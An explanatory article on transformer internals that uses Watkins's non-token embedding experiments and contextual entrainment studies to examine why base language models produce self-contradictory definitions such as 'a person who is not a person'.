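# Why Transformers Repeat a Recent Word When a Needed Fact Is Missing

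## How a transformer arrives at its next word

When a prompt calls for the definition of a word that does not exist, some language models produce "a person who is not a person". *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), a survey of sixteen open models, reports this output from GPT-2-small, Pythia 12b and two OpenLLaMa models. All of them are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. A transformer language model takes in text and gives every possible next piece of text a probability. It has no separate routine for writing definitions. The definition ends in "person" because, after "a person who is not a", that piece had a higher probability than anything else in the vocabulary.

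### Tokens, positions and greedy decoding

The pieces are called tokens. A token is often a whole word with the space in front of it, and sometimes only a fragment of a word. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two open models that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Even a space can change how a word is split. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that "Ralph" is typically one token when a space precedes it and two ("R" and "alph") when none does.

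Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training that represents the token in the model's calculations. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. GPT-2 adds a second vector to each embedding according to the token's place in the prompt, while many later models use position only when they compare tokens with each other. In both designs, a prompt of sixteen tokens gives sixteen positions, each with its own vector. No position has access to the positions after it.

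The models in the survey are base models, trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Chat assistants are also trained to follow instructions. A base model given the words "A typical definition of" continues them as if they were part of a document, which usually produces a reasonable definition. In *Mapping the semantic void*, GPT-J continued a sentence of this form about the word "hatred" with "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility".

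The model outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate rule picks a token from it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the same prompt always gives the same continuation. It picks a token with a probability of 12% over one with 11%, and the resulting text doesn't show how small the difference was. If greedy decoding produces "a person who is not a person", the output therefore shows that the second "person" was the most probable token at that step, but not by how much.

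### The residual stream

A transformer is a stack of layers, 48 of them in the GPT-2 version that Geva and colleagues used and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Each one reads it, computes something, and adds the result to it. If $h_0$ is the vector at some position before the first layer and $h_L$ the vector after the last, then

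$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell\right)$$

where $\text{attn}_\ell$ and $\text{mlp}_\ell$ are what the two parts of layer $\ell$ added at that position. Elhage and colleagues gave this running total the name residual stream, and the picture has held up: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still build their account of the transformer on the same equation.

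The layers' outputs are added together, but they are not independent, because each layer computes its output from the total left by earlier layers. A contribution from layer 5 can affect the result directly, by remaining in the final sum, and indirectly, by changing what layer 20 adds. It stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of the model do this.

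### Attention: where a head looks and what it writes

Only attention moves information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, just embeddings and an output step. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given "a person who is not a", it would have to predict the next word from the final "a" alone.

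The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which run side by side and each add their own output to the stream. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position, using matrices fixed in training: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $i$, it compares the query there with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

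$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the matrix $W_O$ converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. The middle formula is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one.

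Suppose a head at the final position gives the word being defined a score of 4, the word "person" a score of 2, the opening token a score of 0, and everything else a far lower score. The softmax turns the first three scores into weights of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the score of the defined word falls from 4 to 0, the weight on "person" rises to about 79%, although its own score has not changed. The weights always sum to 100%, so when the token a head normally matches is missing, the weight goes to other tokens.

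A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, while its values and $W_O$ determine what it writes to the residual stream. A head that puts most of its weight on "person" can copy that word into the stream, making a repeat more likely. It can also write only that the sentence is about a human being, or write almost nothing because the value vector there is small. Attention weights alone therefore don't show how a head affected the prediction.

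Heads in different layers can also work together. For example, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads as heads that complete sequences already seen in the prompt. These heads rely on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it.

### What the MLP layers add

An MLP works on one position at a time and moves nothing between them. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function $g$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

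$$\text{mlp}(h) = g(h\,W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Each number in the middle is a neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to read this formula, in which a column of $W_{\text{in}}$ is a pattern to detect and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a vector to add when the pattern appears. On this reading, an MLP is a kind of lookup memory. If the stream holds the pattern for a known name, the MLP can add information associated with that name.

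MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. As a rough but common summary, attention routes information, while MLPs transform it and supply stored facts. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads also often store links between a subject and its attributes in their own matrices.

### From the final vector to a probability

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token. For each token $w$ it has a learned output vector $u_w$, and the score, or logit, is the product of the two. A second softmax turns logits into probabilities:

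$$z_w = h_L \cdot u_w, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits, so a difference of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as probable.

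Because $h_L$ is a sum, the logit is a sum as well. Each head, each MLP and the starting embedding has its own term, and the term for a head is simply its output multiplied by $u_w$. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. It allows questions like "how much did this head raise 'soldier' relative to 'person'?" to have a numerical answer. The head's own output is a weighted sum over positions, so the split can go one step further. The share of a head's push for $w$ that came from position $j$ is

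$$a_{nj}\,(v_j W_O) \cdot u_w$$

with $n$ the final position. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, relied on this finer split to tell apart heads that pull facts from a subject and heads that respond to the wording of the question.

Models also rescale the final vector before the output step (layer normalisation), by a factor that depends on the whole vector. For any one prompt that factor is fixed, so it multiplies every term equally and leaves their proportions unchanged. A more serious problem is that the method counts only direct effects. It misses a head that raises the score of "soldier" by feeding a later head, and it credits a head even when a later layer erases that head's output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows that such erasure produces misleading attributions in a four-layer transformer.

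### The word "civilian", step by step

A sensible next word for the prompt "A typical definition of 'civilian' would be 'a person who is not a" is "soldier". A real model may well prefer "member", as in "member of the armed forces", but the process is much the same. Geva and colleagues traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Their account extends naturally to this prompt, though a definition containing a negation is harder than the cases they tested.

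The first step happens at the position of "civilian". The word directly follows a quotation mark, so the tokenizer may split it into pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that information about the separate pieces of a word fades in later layers, and proposes that the model is converting them into a representation of the whole word. Meanwhile, the early MLPs add associations. When Geva and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to translate the vector at a subject's last token back into vocabulary, they found "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". In the upper layers, close to half of the fifty top-ranked tokens were related to the subject, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's raw embeddings. For "civilian", the associations would probably include "military", "war" and "soldier".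 None of this can depend on the question, because "who is not a" comes later and this position has no access to it.

The final position starts with only the embedding of "a". It has to collect from nearby positions the information that a noun comes next, that the noun names a kind of person, and that the thing being defined is not that kind of person. In the factual prompts, such information came from the words around the subject and reached the final position first. Information from the subject itself arrived in later layers. By then the query at the final position can reflect what the sentence needs, and an attention head can match it against "civilian" and copy over the contrasting term. Geva and colleagues observed attention extracting the answer in this way in roughly 70% of predictions.

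Chughtai and colleagues found that several components contribute to the answer, rather than one head extracting it. In Pythia-2.8b, given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attended to "Colosseum" and raised the scores of both "Italy" and "Rome". Others attended to "country of" and raised the scores of many countries, without particularly favoring the right one, and the MLPs at the final position did much the same. "Italy" scored highest because it got a boost from both the subject and the relation. Some heads that attended to the subject did not depend on the question. For example, one still raised the score of "basketball" when the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country.

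"Soldier" would have to win in the same way, and "person" is a serious rival, since it is also a noun for a human being and already stands in the prompt where heads can copy it. With invented numbers, the sum at the final position might look like this:

| Contribution to the logit | "soldier" | "person" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads reading "civilian" | 5 | 1 |
| Heads reading the earlier "person" | 1 | 3 |
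| Heads reading "who is not a" | 2 | 2 |
| MLP layers | 2 | 2 |
| Starting embedding of "a" | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

"Soldier" leads "person" by 1, so it is about 2.7 times as probable, and greedy decoding picks it. Without the first row, the totals are 5 for "soldier" and 8 for "person", which makes "person" about twenty times as probable. This example keeps the other rows fixed, but in a real model they would shift too, because the later heads and MLPs take their input from a stream that lacks the missing heads' output.

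## Definitions that contradict themselves, and a proposed explanation

Striking out the row for heads reading "civilian" has a rough counterpart in real models. Matthew Watkins, who writes on the forum LessWrong as mwatkins, took a definition prompt and replaced only the word being defined with a vector that belongs to no word. He reported the results in a series of posts between December 2023 and April 2024.

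Watkins came to the experiment by accident while studying how GPT-J encodes spelling. For *Mapping the semantic void*, he pushed the embedding of " hatred" increasingly far along the direction that represents its first letter, to see whether the model could still define the word. Small pushes changed little. A larger one produced the circular definition "a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something", and one twice that size produced "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Pushing embeddings in random directions had the same effect, so he began sampling points in embedding space directly instead of starting from words.

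### Prompting for a word that isn't there

The prompt was

> A typical definition of '[vector]' would be '

and the model continued after the last quotation mark. To choose the vector, Watkins averaged all the model's token embeddings, which gives a central point, the centroid. He then fixed a distance and picked a random point that far from the centroid. In GPT-J about 95% of tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, so a random point at distance 1 is as far out as a real word. It is still very unlikely to be near one, because the embeddings have 4,096 entries and there are far more directions than words. Watkins calls such points "nokens" or "ghost tokens". The plainer term is non-token embeddings.

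Watkins's *Mapping the semantic void*, published on 14 December 2023, covered only GPT-J, with 100 points at each of 112 distances. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* followed on 19 April 2024 and extended the experiment to sixteen base models: two sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J, seven Pythia models, four OpenLLaMa models, Mistral 7b and StableLM 3b. It used 50 points per distance, and for GPT-J the distances ran from 0.01 to 10,000.

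Under the heading "an X that isn't an X" he lists one output each from thirteen of the sixteen models. These are eight of them, with the distance of the sampled point and, for comparison, the average distance of that model's real tokens:

| Model | Output | Distance of the point | Average distance of real tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2-small | a person who is not a person | 10 | 3.39 |
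| GPT-2-xl | a thing that is not a thing | 2 | 1.84 |
| GPT-J | a period of time that is not a period of time | 115.58 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 410m | a man who is not a man | 1 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 1b | a piece of music that is not a piece of music | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| OpenLLaMa 3b | a person who is not a person | 5000 | 1.25 |
| OpenLLaMa 7b | a thing that is not a thing | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| StableLM 3b | a word that is not a word | 0.1 | 0.34 |

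The list has nothing from Pythia 70m, Pythia 6.9b or Mistral 7b. The contradiction doesn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt, since GPT-J also produced "a thing that is not a thing" after "According to the dictionary, '[vector]' means".

Watkins also ran a prompt with nothing between the quotation marks. This empty-string prompt contains only ordinary tokens, so it doesn't involve altered embeddings. With greedy decoding, OpenLLaMa 3b produced "a person who is a member of a group or organization", and Pythia 2.8b and 12b both described somebody "not a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". A colleague with access to the base version of GPT-4 got "a person who is not a member of the clergy", and got it again with nearly a dozen wordings of the prompt. Watkins had expected definitions of emptiness or silence but found none. None of the greedy empty-string outputs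 he lists has the form "an X that is not an X".

### How often the contradiction appears

Watkins gives examples of the contradiction but doesn't report how often it occurs. He did publish each model's complete outputs, which allow a rough count.

*Pythia-1b-deduped* lists about 400 definitions from Pythia 1b at the eight smallest distances, from 0.1 to 5. About 20 have the form "an X that is not an X", while about 100 begin with "a person who is a member of" or "a person who is not a member of". *OpenLLaMa-3b* shows a much wider gap. Only two of its 600 definitions up to distance 50 clearly contradict themselves, both of them "a person or thing that is not a person or thing", while group membership appears at almost every distance. For GPT-J, Watkins sampled 1,000 points at the distances where real tokens lie, and in *1000 random noken definitions* he classed 62.9% of the results as about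 membership.

In the Pythia 1b outputs, repetition also depends heavily on the kind-word. "A thing that is not a" occurs 17 times at those eight distances, and the next word is always "thing". "A person who is not a" opens about 60 definitions, and the next word is "member" nearly nine times out of ten and never "person". (The one "person who is not a person" has "to be" in front of it.) A likely reason is that "member of" is a stock continuation of "a person who is not a" in English, while "a thing that is not a" has no comparable continuation. Whatever produces the repetition has to outweigh the stock phrase, and in this model it almost never does.

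Some outputs contradict themselves without repeating the kind-word. Pythia 1b described somebody as "not a member of the group of which he is a member" and, once, as "a person who is not a member of the species Homo sapiens". The second can't come from copying a word, because "Homo sapiens" doesn't appear earlier in the text.

Outputs at the other extreme only repeat a phrase. At distance 0.01 from the centroid, all fifty of OpenLLaMa 3b's outputs were the loop "is a person who is a person who is a person who". At 0.1, fifteen of the fifty repeated "would be" and a quotation mark, which is a piece of the prompt. By 0.25 the loops had gone, and 43 of the fifty outputs were about a member of "a group or organization".

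### The fallback hypothesis

On 21 April 2024, two days after the survey appeared, Wuschel Schulz proposed a mechanism for the contradictory definitions in a comment below *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*. This is the fallback hypothesis, and it has five premises:

1. The model starts with a frame that suits many definitions, "a [kind-word] that is not a [condition]", and fills in a common kind-word such as "person" or "thing".
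2. To supply the condition, an attention head attends back to the word being defined.
3. That position holds no information, because the vector there belongs to no token, so the head writes nothing to the residual stream.
4. Simpler patterns, which the head's output would normally override, now dominate the prediction. Word repetition is one of them. Schulz adds that transformers learn it very quickly and often overdo it.
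5. The kind-word is the repeated word that fits the grammar, so the model predicts it.

The premise about the frame is the easiest to accept because the outputs contain many such frames, but it depends on the prompt. With "According to the dictionary", GPT-J's outputs close to the centroid were mostly "'to be' or 'to become'", which has no slot for a condition.

Watkins had already collected some evidence that the information goes missing. In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), he took ten words that GPT-J defines well and moved each embedding step by step towards the centroid. The model still defined " broccoli" as a vegetable down to a distance of about 0.53. Just above 0.5 it produced "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family", and below that only definitions about groups. The break was sharper with " transistor": at 0.558 the model defined it as a device that amplifies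 a signal, and at 0.548 as a person in a group of people. There seems to be a point past which the model can no longer recover the word and switches to a stock phrase, rather than giving gradually vaguer definitions.

This shows what happens to the output, but it doesn't show that any head "writes nothing". A random vector still gives a head a key and a value, and the head's attention weights must always sum to one, so what heads do when nothing matches is a separate question.

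The counts are hard to reconcile with the last two premises as Schulz stated them. If missing information were enough to cause repetition, the empty-string prompt should cause it too, because it contains no word to attend to. It produces "member" instead, as does nearly every "person who is not a" in Pythia 1b. The hypothesis can be amended to fit these results. "Member of a group" is itself a simple pattern that a model could learn from phrase frequency alone, so both outputs may be what remains when the model retrieves no fact. Repetition would then occur only where no stock phrase is stronger. This is a weaker claim than Schulz's, since it no longer explains by itself why GPT-2-small or Pythia 12b sometimes ended on "person" when "member" was available.

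### Other explanations

Adam Scherlis, also commenting on the April post, attributed much of the strangeness to low temperature. Temperature controls how often the decoder picks less probable tokens. At zero it always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Scherlis argued that a greedy decoder can end up with an oddly specific phrase even though each word is likely given the words before it. "A person who is not a member" is vague, but "Church" is an obvious next word after "a member of the", and "England" is another after "the Church of". Scherlis also noted that since 2018 the Mormon church has asked people to refer to "members of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", and few other phrases begin with "members of the Church of".

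Watkins's own results give this decent support. When the GPT-4 base model's prompt ended in "not a member of the Church", over 30% of continuations at temperature 0.5 named the Latter-day Saints, and almost all the rest named the Church of England. Scherlis predicted that sampling at temperature 1 would give a much more representative set of definitions. Watkins's GPT-4 samples at 0.33 and 0.5 still contained plenty of group membership, religion and holes, but these temperatures are below 1, so they only partly test the prediction.

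Scherlis gives a good account of how "not a member" leads to a particular church. He was not trying to explain "a thing that is not a thing", and his argument doesn't cover it. Greedy decoding doesn't explain why "thing" is the top token.

Watkins guessed that the contradictory definitions arise because a model might treat some non-token embeddings as something like an empty string. An empty string is arguably "a word that isn't a word", so the output would be a fair description of what the model had received. He called this "very flimsy speculation". It fits "a word that is not a word" best, and perhaps "a thing that is not a thing". The full outputs contain a few similar definitions, such as "a thing that is not real" from Pythia 1b and "a word or phrase that is used to fill a blank in a sentence" from OpenLLaMa 3b. But nobody would describe an absence as a piece of music that is not a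 piece of music, or as a period of time that is not a period of time. The larger problem is that the actual empty string should be the clearest case on his account, yet it does not lead to such definitions in any of the models for which Watkins lists a result.

The most technical rival explanation is layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size before every attention and MLP part and before the output step. In a comment on the December post, Joseph Miller objected that Watkins had ignored this rescaling and that it was probably playing a crucial role. Points at a distance of 1,000 or 10,000 are far longer vectors than any the model processed in training, so the rescaling could have odd effects on them.

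In a comment on Watkins's February post, the user jacob_drori proposed an explanation but said it was unchecked. Suppose an early head attends to "definition" and adds a marker to the defined word's position, meaning "this is the token being defined". A later head at the end of the prompt attends to the marked position and copies information from it. Lengthening the word's embedding does not lengthen the marker, because an attention weight can't exceed 1. If the embedding and the marker both have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the marker's length is about 0.7 after their sum is rescaled to length 1. If the embedding has length 1,000, the marker's length falls to about 0.001. The later head then can't detect the marker, and the model gives a generic definition.

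The account fits the results of the " broccoli" experiment at large distances. As Watkins pushed the embedding outwards, GPT-J kept producing plant definitions up to a distance of about 145, then switched to definitions about group membership. The account explains less near the centroid. Drori describes that case as an embedding shrunk to zero, but GPT-J's centroid is about 1.7 away from zero. A vector there has a fairly normal length and lacks only what would distinguish one word from another.

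Drori and Schulz agree that attention retrieves nothing and that the model then falls back on something generic. But Drori thinks the head can't find the right position, while Schulz thinks it finds the position and there is nothing there to retrieve.

Watkins answered the layer-normalisation argument by prompting with the empty string. That prompt contains no outsized vector but still produces definitions about people who are or are not members of groups, so he concluded that layer normalisation could not be central. This is convincing for the membership definitions, although outsized vectors could still be a second cause of them. It doesn't settle the matter for "an X that is not an X", which never appears in his lists of empty-string outputs. The distances in the table are better evidence for that form. GPT-2-xl produced "a thing that is not a thing" at distance 2, compared with an average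 of 1.84 for its real tokens, and OpenLLaMa 7b produced it at 1.25, compared with an average of 1.34. Those vectors are about as far out as those of ordinary words, so their size can't explain the contradiction.

### Schulz's three predictions

Schulz attached three predictions to the hypothesis, all of which someone with access to a model's internals could check:

1. Suppress attention to the kind-word at the position where the model predicts the condition, and the model will give a reasonable condition.
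2. Use the logit lens to find the layer at which the transformer settles on the kind-word as the last token, and it will be a relatively early layer.
3. Replace the non-token with a real, normal word and repeat the earlier experiment, and the model will settle on the kind-word in a later layer.

Another user, eggsyntax, asked what "a reasonable condition" meant. Schulz gave the example "A Person, who is not a Librarian", because some people are librarians and some are not. An ungrammatical ending such as "who is not a and" or another contradiction would not count. Schulz said the prediction would be wrong if the model still produced "a person who is not a person" with attention to "person" suppressed. That result would mean the model had derived the definition from the synthetic token alone and did, in that sense, "really believe" it.

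That is a clear condition for failure, but the test is easy to pass. "Librarian" would pass even if it had nothing to do with the defined word. "Member of a group" would also pass, and the Pythia 1b outputs suggest it is the most likely replacement once "person" is ruled out. A pass would show that the repetition depended on attention to the earlier word, but not that it was filling in for a missing fact, because a model that copied "person" for some other reason would behave the same way.

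Taken literally, the prediction about real words requires the model to end a definition on the kind-word even when it has learned the word being defined. But a model that has learned what "civilian" means should not end on "person". One way to fix the prediction is to make it about how both candidates' scores change through the layers. "Person" might lead for a while with a real word before losing to the correct condition, whereas with a non-token it would take the lead and keep it.

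### "Civilian" as the control

To pin down what the real-word comparison would look like, eggsyntax proposed the word "goy", with the expectation that the model would complete "a person who is not a" with "Jew" whether or not anyone suppressed attention to "person". As eggsyntax admitted, the word is unusual and slangy. "Civilian" does the same job better. It is a common word, its ordinary definition is negative, and the kind-word in that definition is "person". The two prompts can therefore be identical except in one place:

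> A typical definition of 'civilian' would be 'a person who is not a
>
> A typical definition of '[vector]' would be 'a person who is not a

If the fallback hypothesis is right, suppressing attention to "person" should have little effect on the answer to the "civilian" prompt, where a stored fact determines it, but should change the answer to the other prompt.

Ranking "member" first doesn't show that a model recalled the meaning of "civilian", because "member" is both a correct next word and the stock continuation when there is no word to define. The full phrase isn't conclusive either, since OpenLLaMa 3b produced "a person who is not a member of the armed forces" for random points too, once at distance 50 and three times at distance 100. A safer measure is the score of "soldier" relative to "person", and how much it rises when "civilian" replaces the random vector. The random vectors must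 also lead to "person". Watkins's lists include a few that do, but most points in Pythia 1b would give "member" and leave no repetition to explain.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the three predictions or repeated Watkins's survey on newer models. The closest thing to a repetition is a single output in the comments on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*. A reader gave the empty-string prompt to cosmo-1b, a small model trained mostly on synthetic text, and got "the set of all functions from X to Y". One output is very weak evidence, but it mentions no person or group, which would make sense if the membership definitions come from the kind of text the other models were trained on.

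## Favouring any word that has already appeared

The fallback hypothesis requires that language models tend to repeat words anyway, and that a stored fact usually outweighs this tendency. Researchers have measured such a tendency, called contextual entrainment, in which a token's score rises merely because the token appeared earlier in the prompt. This happens even with words that make no sense as a continuation. Still, predicting a recent word is often a good strategy in the kind of text that models learn from.

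### Why repetition is a good bet

In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), Church split Associated Press news articles into halves and counted how often words from the first half reappeared in the second. In articles from 1990, "hostages" appeared in the second half about 1.5% of the time. Of the 1,143 articles with the word in the first half, 638 (56%) had it again in the second, compared with 0.7% of the articles without it in the first half.

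This effect depends far more on a word's content than on how common it is. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally frequent, but one "Kennedy" raised the chance of another to between 27% and 40%, depending on the year, while one "except" raised it only to about 5%. The effect was strongest for distinctive surnames such as "Noriega", which had about a 0.6% chance of appearing in an article. If mentions were independent, about one article in 28,000 would contain two, but about one in 220 did. Church gives no figures for "person" or "thing". Although they are nouns, they reveal little about an article's topic, so they may behave more like "except" than like "Noriega".

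Speech-recognition researchers were already exploiting this in the 1980s. A recogniser often has to choose between words that sound alike, and the usual language models of the time looked only at the previous word or two. In 1988, Kuhn, in *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, proposed adding a cache, a running record of the latest words. Kuhn and de Mori (1990), in *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*, went on to test a combined model on a corpus of British English. The simplest cache model mixes two estimates:

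$$P(w) = \lambda\,P_{\text{cache}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{general}}(w)$$

Suppose a word normally has a probability of 1 in 100,000 but appeared once in the last 200 words. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the cache adds 0.2 × 1/200, or 0.001, which makes the word about 100 times as probable as before.

Kuhn kept a cache of the last 200 words for each part of speech. When the next word in the test text was a singular noun, the noun cache already contained it 25.8% of the time. Giving the cache a weight of 0.2 multiplied the probability of the correct noun by 2.3 on average. With a weight of 0.9, the model did worse than with no cache, because other evidence could no longer outweigh the recent words.

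A transformer has no separate cache, but it learns from text with the same tendency to repeat words, and attention gives it access to every earlier word. One would expect it to learn something like a general preference for words already in the prompt. Even so, "person" is not a sensible guess after "a person who is not a". Church counted words that came back anywhere in the second half of an article, and a word can be very likely to return at some point but still be a poor guess for a given position.

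### Entrainment in five models

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named contextual entrainment and measured it as the change in a token's logit when some context comes before a question:

$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context, question}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \text{question})$$

Their questions covered 15 kinds of simple fact, such as capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit. One was "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". In front of it they put a true sentence about another fruit, a true sentence about something else, or a single random word. The word in the context that could compete with the right answer is the distractor. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

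| Context | Example | Rise in the distractor's logit | Distractor's probability | Right answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | 4.08 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | Promotion | 4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The distractor's logit rose in all three settings in all five models tested, including GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. Distractors usually start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could make them 10 to 100 times as probable. Even so, a random word in Llama-3.1-8B ended up with a probability of about 0.3%, roughly a hundredth of the right answer's.

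A related sentence often helped the right answer as well. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". Adding "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" in front made clear what kind of word should come next, and the model switched to "Spanish".

The fourth kind of context was counterfactual, for example "On the inside, bananas are green." False sentences made the model favour their distractors more than true sentences did, so the strength of entrainment must depend partly on the sentence's meaning. But random words also produced entrainment, so it doesn't require a meaningful connection to the question.

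Entrainment also doesn't need a repeated prefix, which distinguishes it from induction, where a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A comes again. "Promotion" is the first word of the prompt, so no earlier word could recur and trigger it. The other contexts don't separate the two mechanisms as clearly. In the banana example, "are" comes just before "white" and also ends the question, so induction could account for part of the rise. In the definition prompt, "a" precedes the first "person" and also ends the prompt, so both mechanisms would favour "person".

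### Finding the heads responsible

To locate entrainment inside Llama-3.1-8B, Niu and colleagues gave each of its 1,024 attention heads a switch that multiplies the head's output by 1 or 0. Testing every combination is impossible, so they learned the switch settings by gradient descent. A hard on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the method uses the hard setting to run the model and a smoothed, partly random version of it to work out the adjustments. The settings minimise

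$$\mathcal{L} = (z_{\text{distractor}} - z_{\text{correct}}) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected share of heads switched off})$$

where $z$ is a logit. The first term falls as the right answer pulls ahead of the distractor, and the second discourages switching off heads unnecessarily.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. With every head active, a distracting sentence raised the distractor's logit by 4.24 and moved its average rank among possible next tokens from 1,756.7 to 37.5. With those 36 heads turned off, the sentence raised the logit by only 0.14, and the average rank was 1,289.6. These results are for countries that were not used in the search.

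In one example, the context "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" came before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" ranked second among the predicted next tokens, although it appeared nowhere in the prompt, and "Moscow" ranked fourth. Switching off the heads pushed "Berlin" down to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. So the heads do more than copy words, and seem to carry over what the context is about, including a related fact that the model has to supply.

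The number 36 is not very reliable, since five further runs of the search on capital cities selected between 60 and 96 heads. Any two of these runs shared about 32% to 55% of their combined heads, which is far more than the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but the runs were far from selecting the same set each time. Different groups of heads can apparently produce much the same effect.

Switching off the heads for capitals reduced accuracy only slightly on most other tasks, when an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top three tokens. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points or less on correcting spelling and translating words from examples, and two-digit addition was unaffected. Counting only the top token, accuracy on the countries of landmarks fell from 72% to 54.5%, while accuracy on the languages of countries rose from 37% to 60.3%. Niu and colleagues consider the top-token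 figures unreliable because many questions have several good answers, such as the colour of an apple. Their concern is reasonable, but greedy decoding always picks the top token, so switching off these heads in a definition prompt could change the output for reasons unrelated to repetition.

### Different heads for every relation?

The search selected a different set of heads for each kind of fact, from 30 for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a task or relation, with some overlap. If so, finding the heads responsible for "a thing that is not a thing" would require a separate search on definitions.

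Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested that conclusion with 19 relations, again mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where "Tokyo" competes with "Beijing". Because some distractors do far more damage than others, they measured how much of the damage an intervention undoes. Let $M$ be the right answer's lead over the distractor in logits. Normalised recovery is

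$$R = \frac{M_{\text{context, heads off}} - M_{\text{context}}}{M_{\text{no context}} - M_{\text{context}}}$$

For example, suppose "Beijing" leads "Tokyo" by 6 with no context and by 2 after the sentence about Japan, so the sentence has reduced the lead by 4. If switching off some heads brings the lead back to 5, it restores 3 of the 4 lost, and the recovery is 0.75. If the lead goes up to 8, the recovery is 1.5, and "Beijing" is further ahead than it was with no context.

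A set of 80 heads found by searching all the relations together had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly better than the 1.40 for sets of the same size found by searching only the relation in question. The general set shared about 33 heads on average with each single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance, and 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one single-relation set. Heads that the separate searches rarely selected had almost no effect, with a recovery of 0.08. The general set also did less damage to performance on ordinary factual questions with no distractor.

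A set of heads transferred best to other questions about the same relation, and slightly better to similar relations than to unrelated ones. But most of the effect seems to come from shared heads, and the main results also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. This makes it more plausible that the same heads are involved in definitions, a task that none of these searches covered.

There are two complications. First, some of the shared heads may be induction heads, because "is" comes before "Tokyo" and again at the end of the prompt. Second, average recoveries well above 1 mean that switching off the heads does more than cancel the distraction. The search rewards any increase in the right answer's lead, however large, so it can also select heads that suppress the right answer for some other reason.

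### Whole sentences

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) extended the measurement from one token to a whole sentence, using 26 models from seven families. For example, they might put "Paris is part of France." before "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measure how probable the Paris sentence becomes as the answer. To compare sentences of different lengths, they average the change in log-probability over each sentence's tokens.

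In the six models examined most closely, the average rise was 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as probable. Added context also made the models' answers less accurate. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4% of the questions correctly with no context, 44.7% after a true sentence about something else, and 22.4% after a false sentence about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France."

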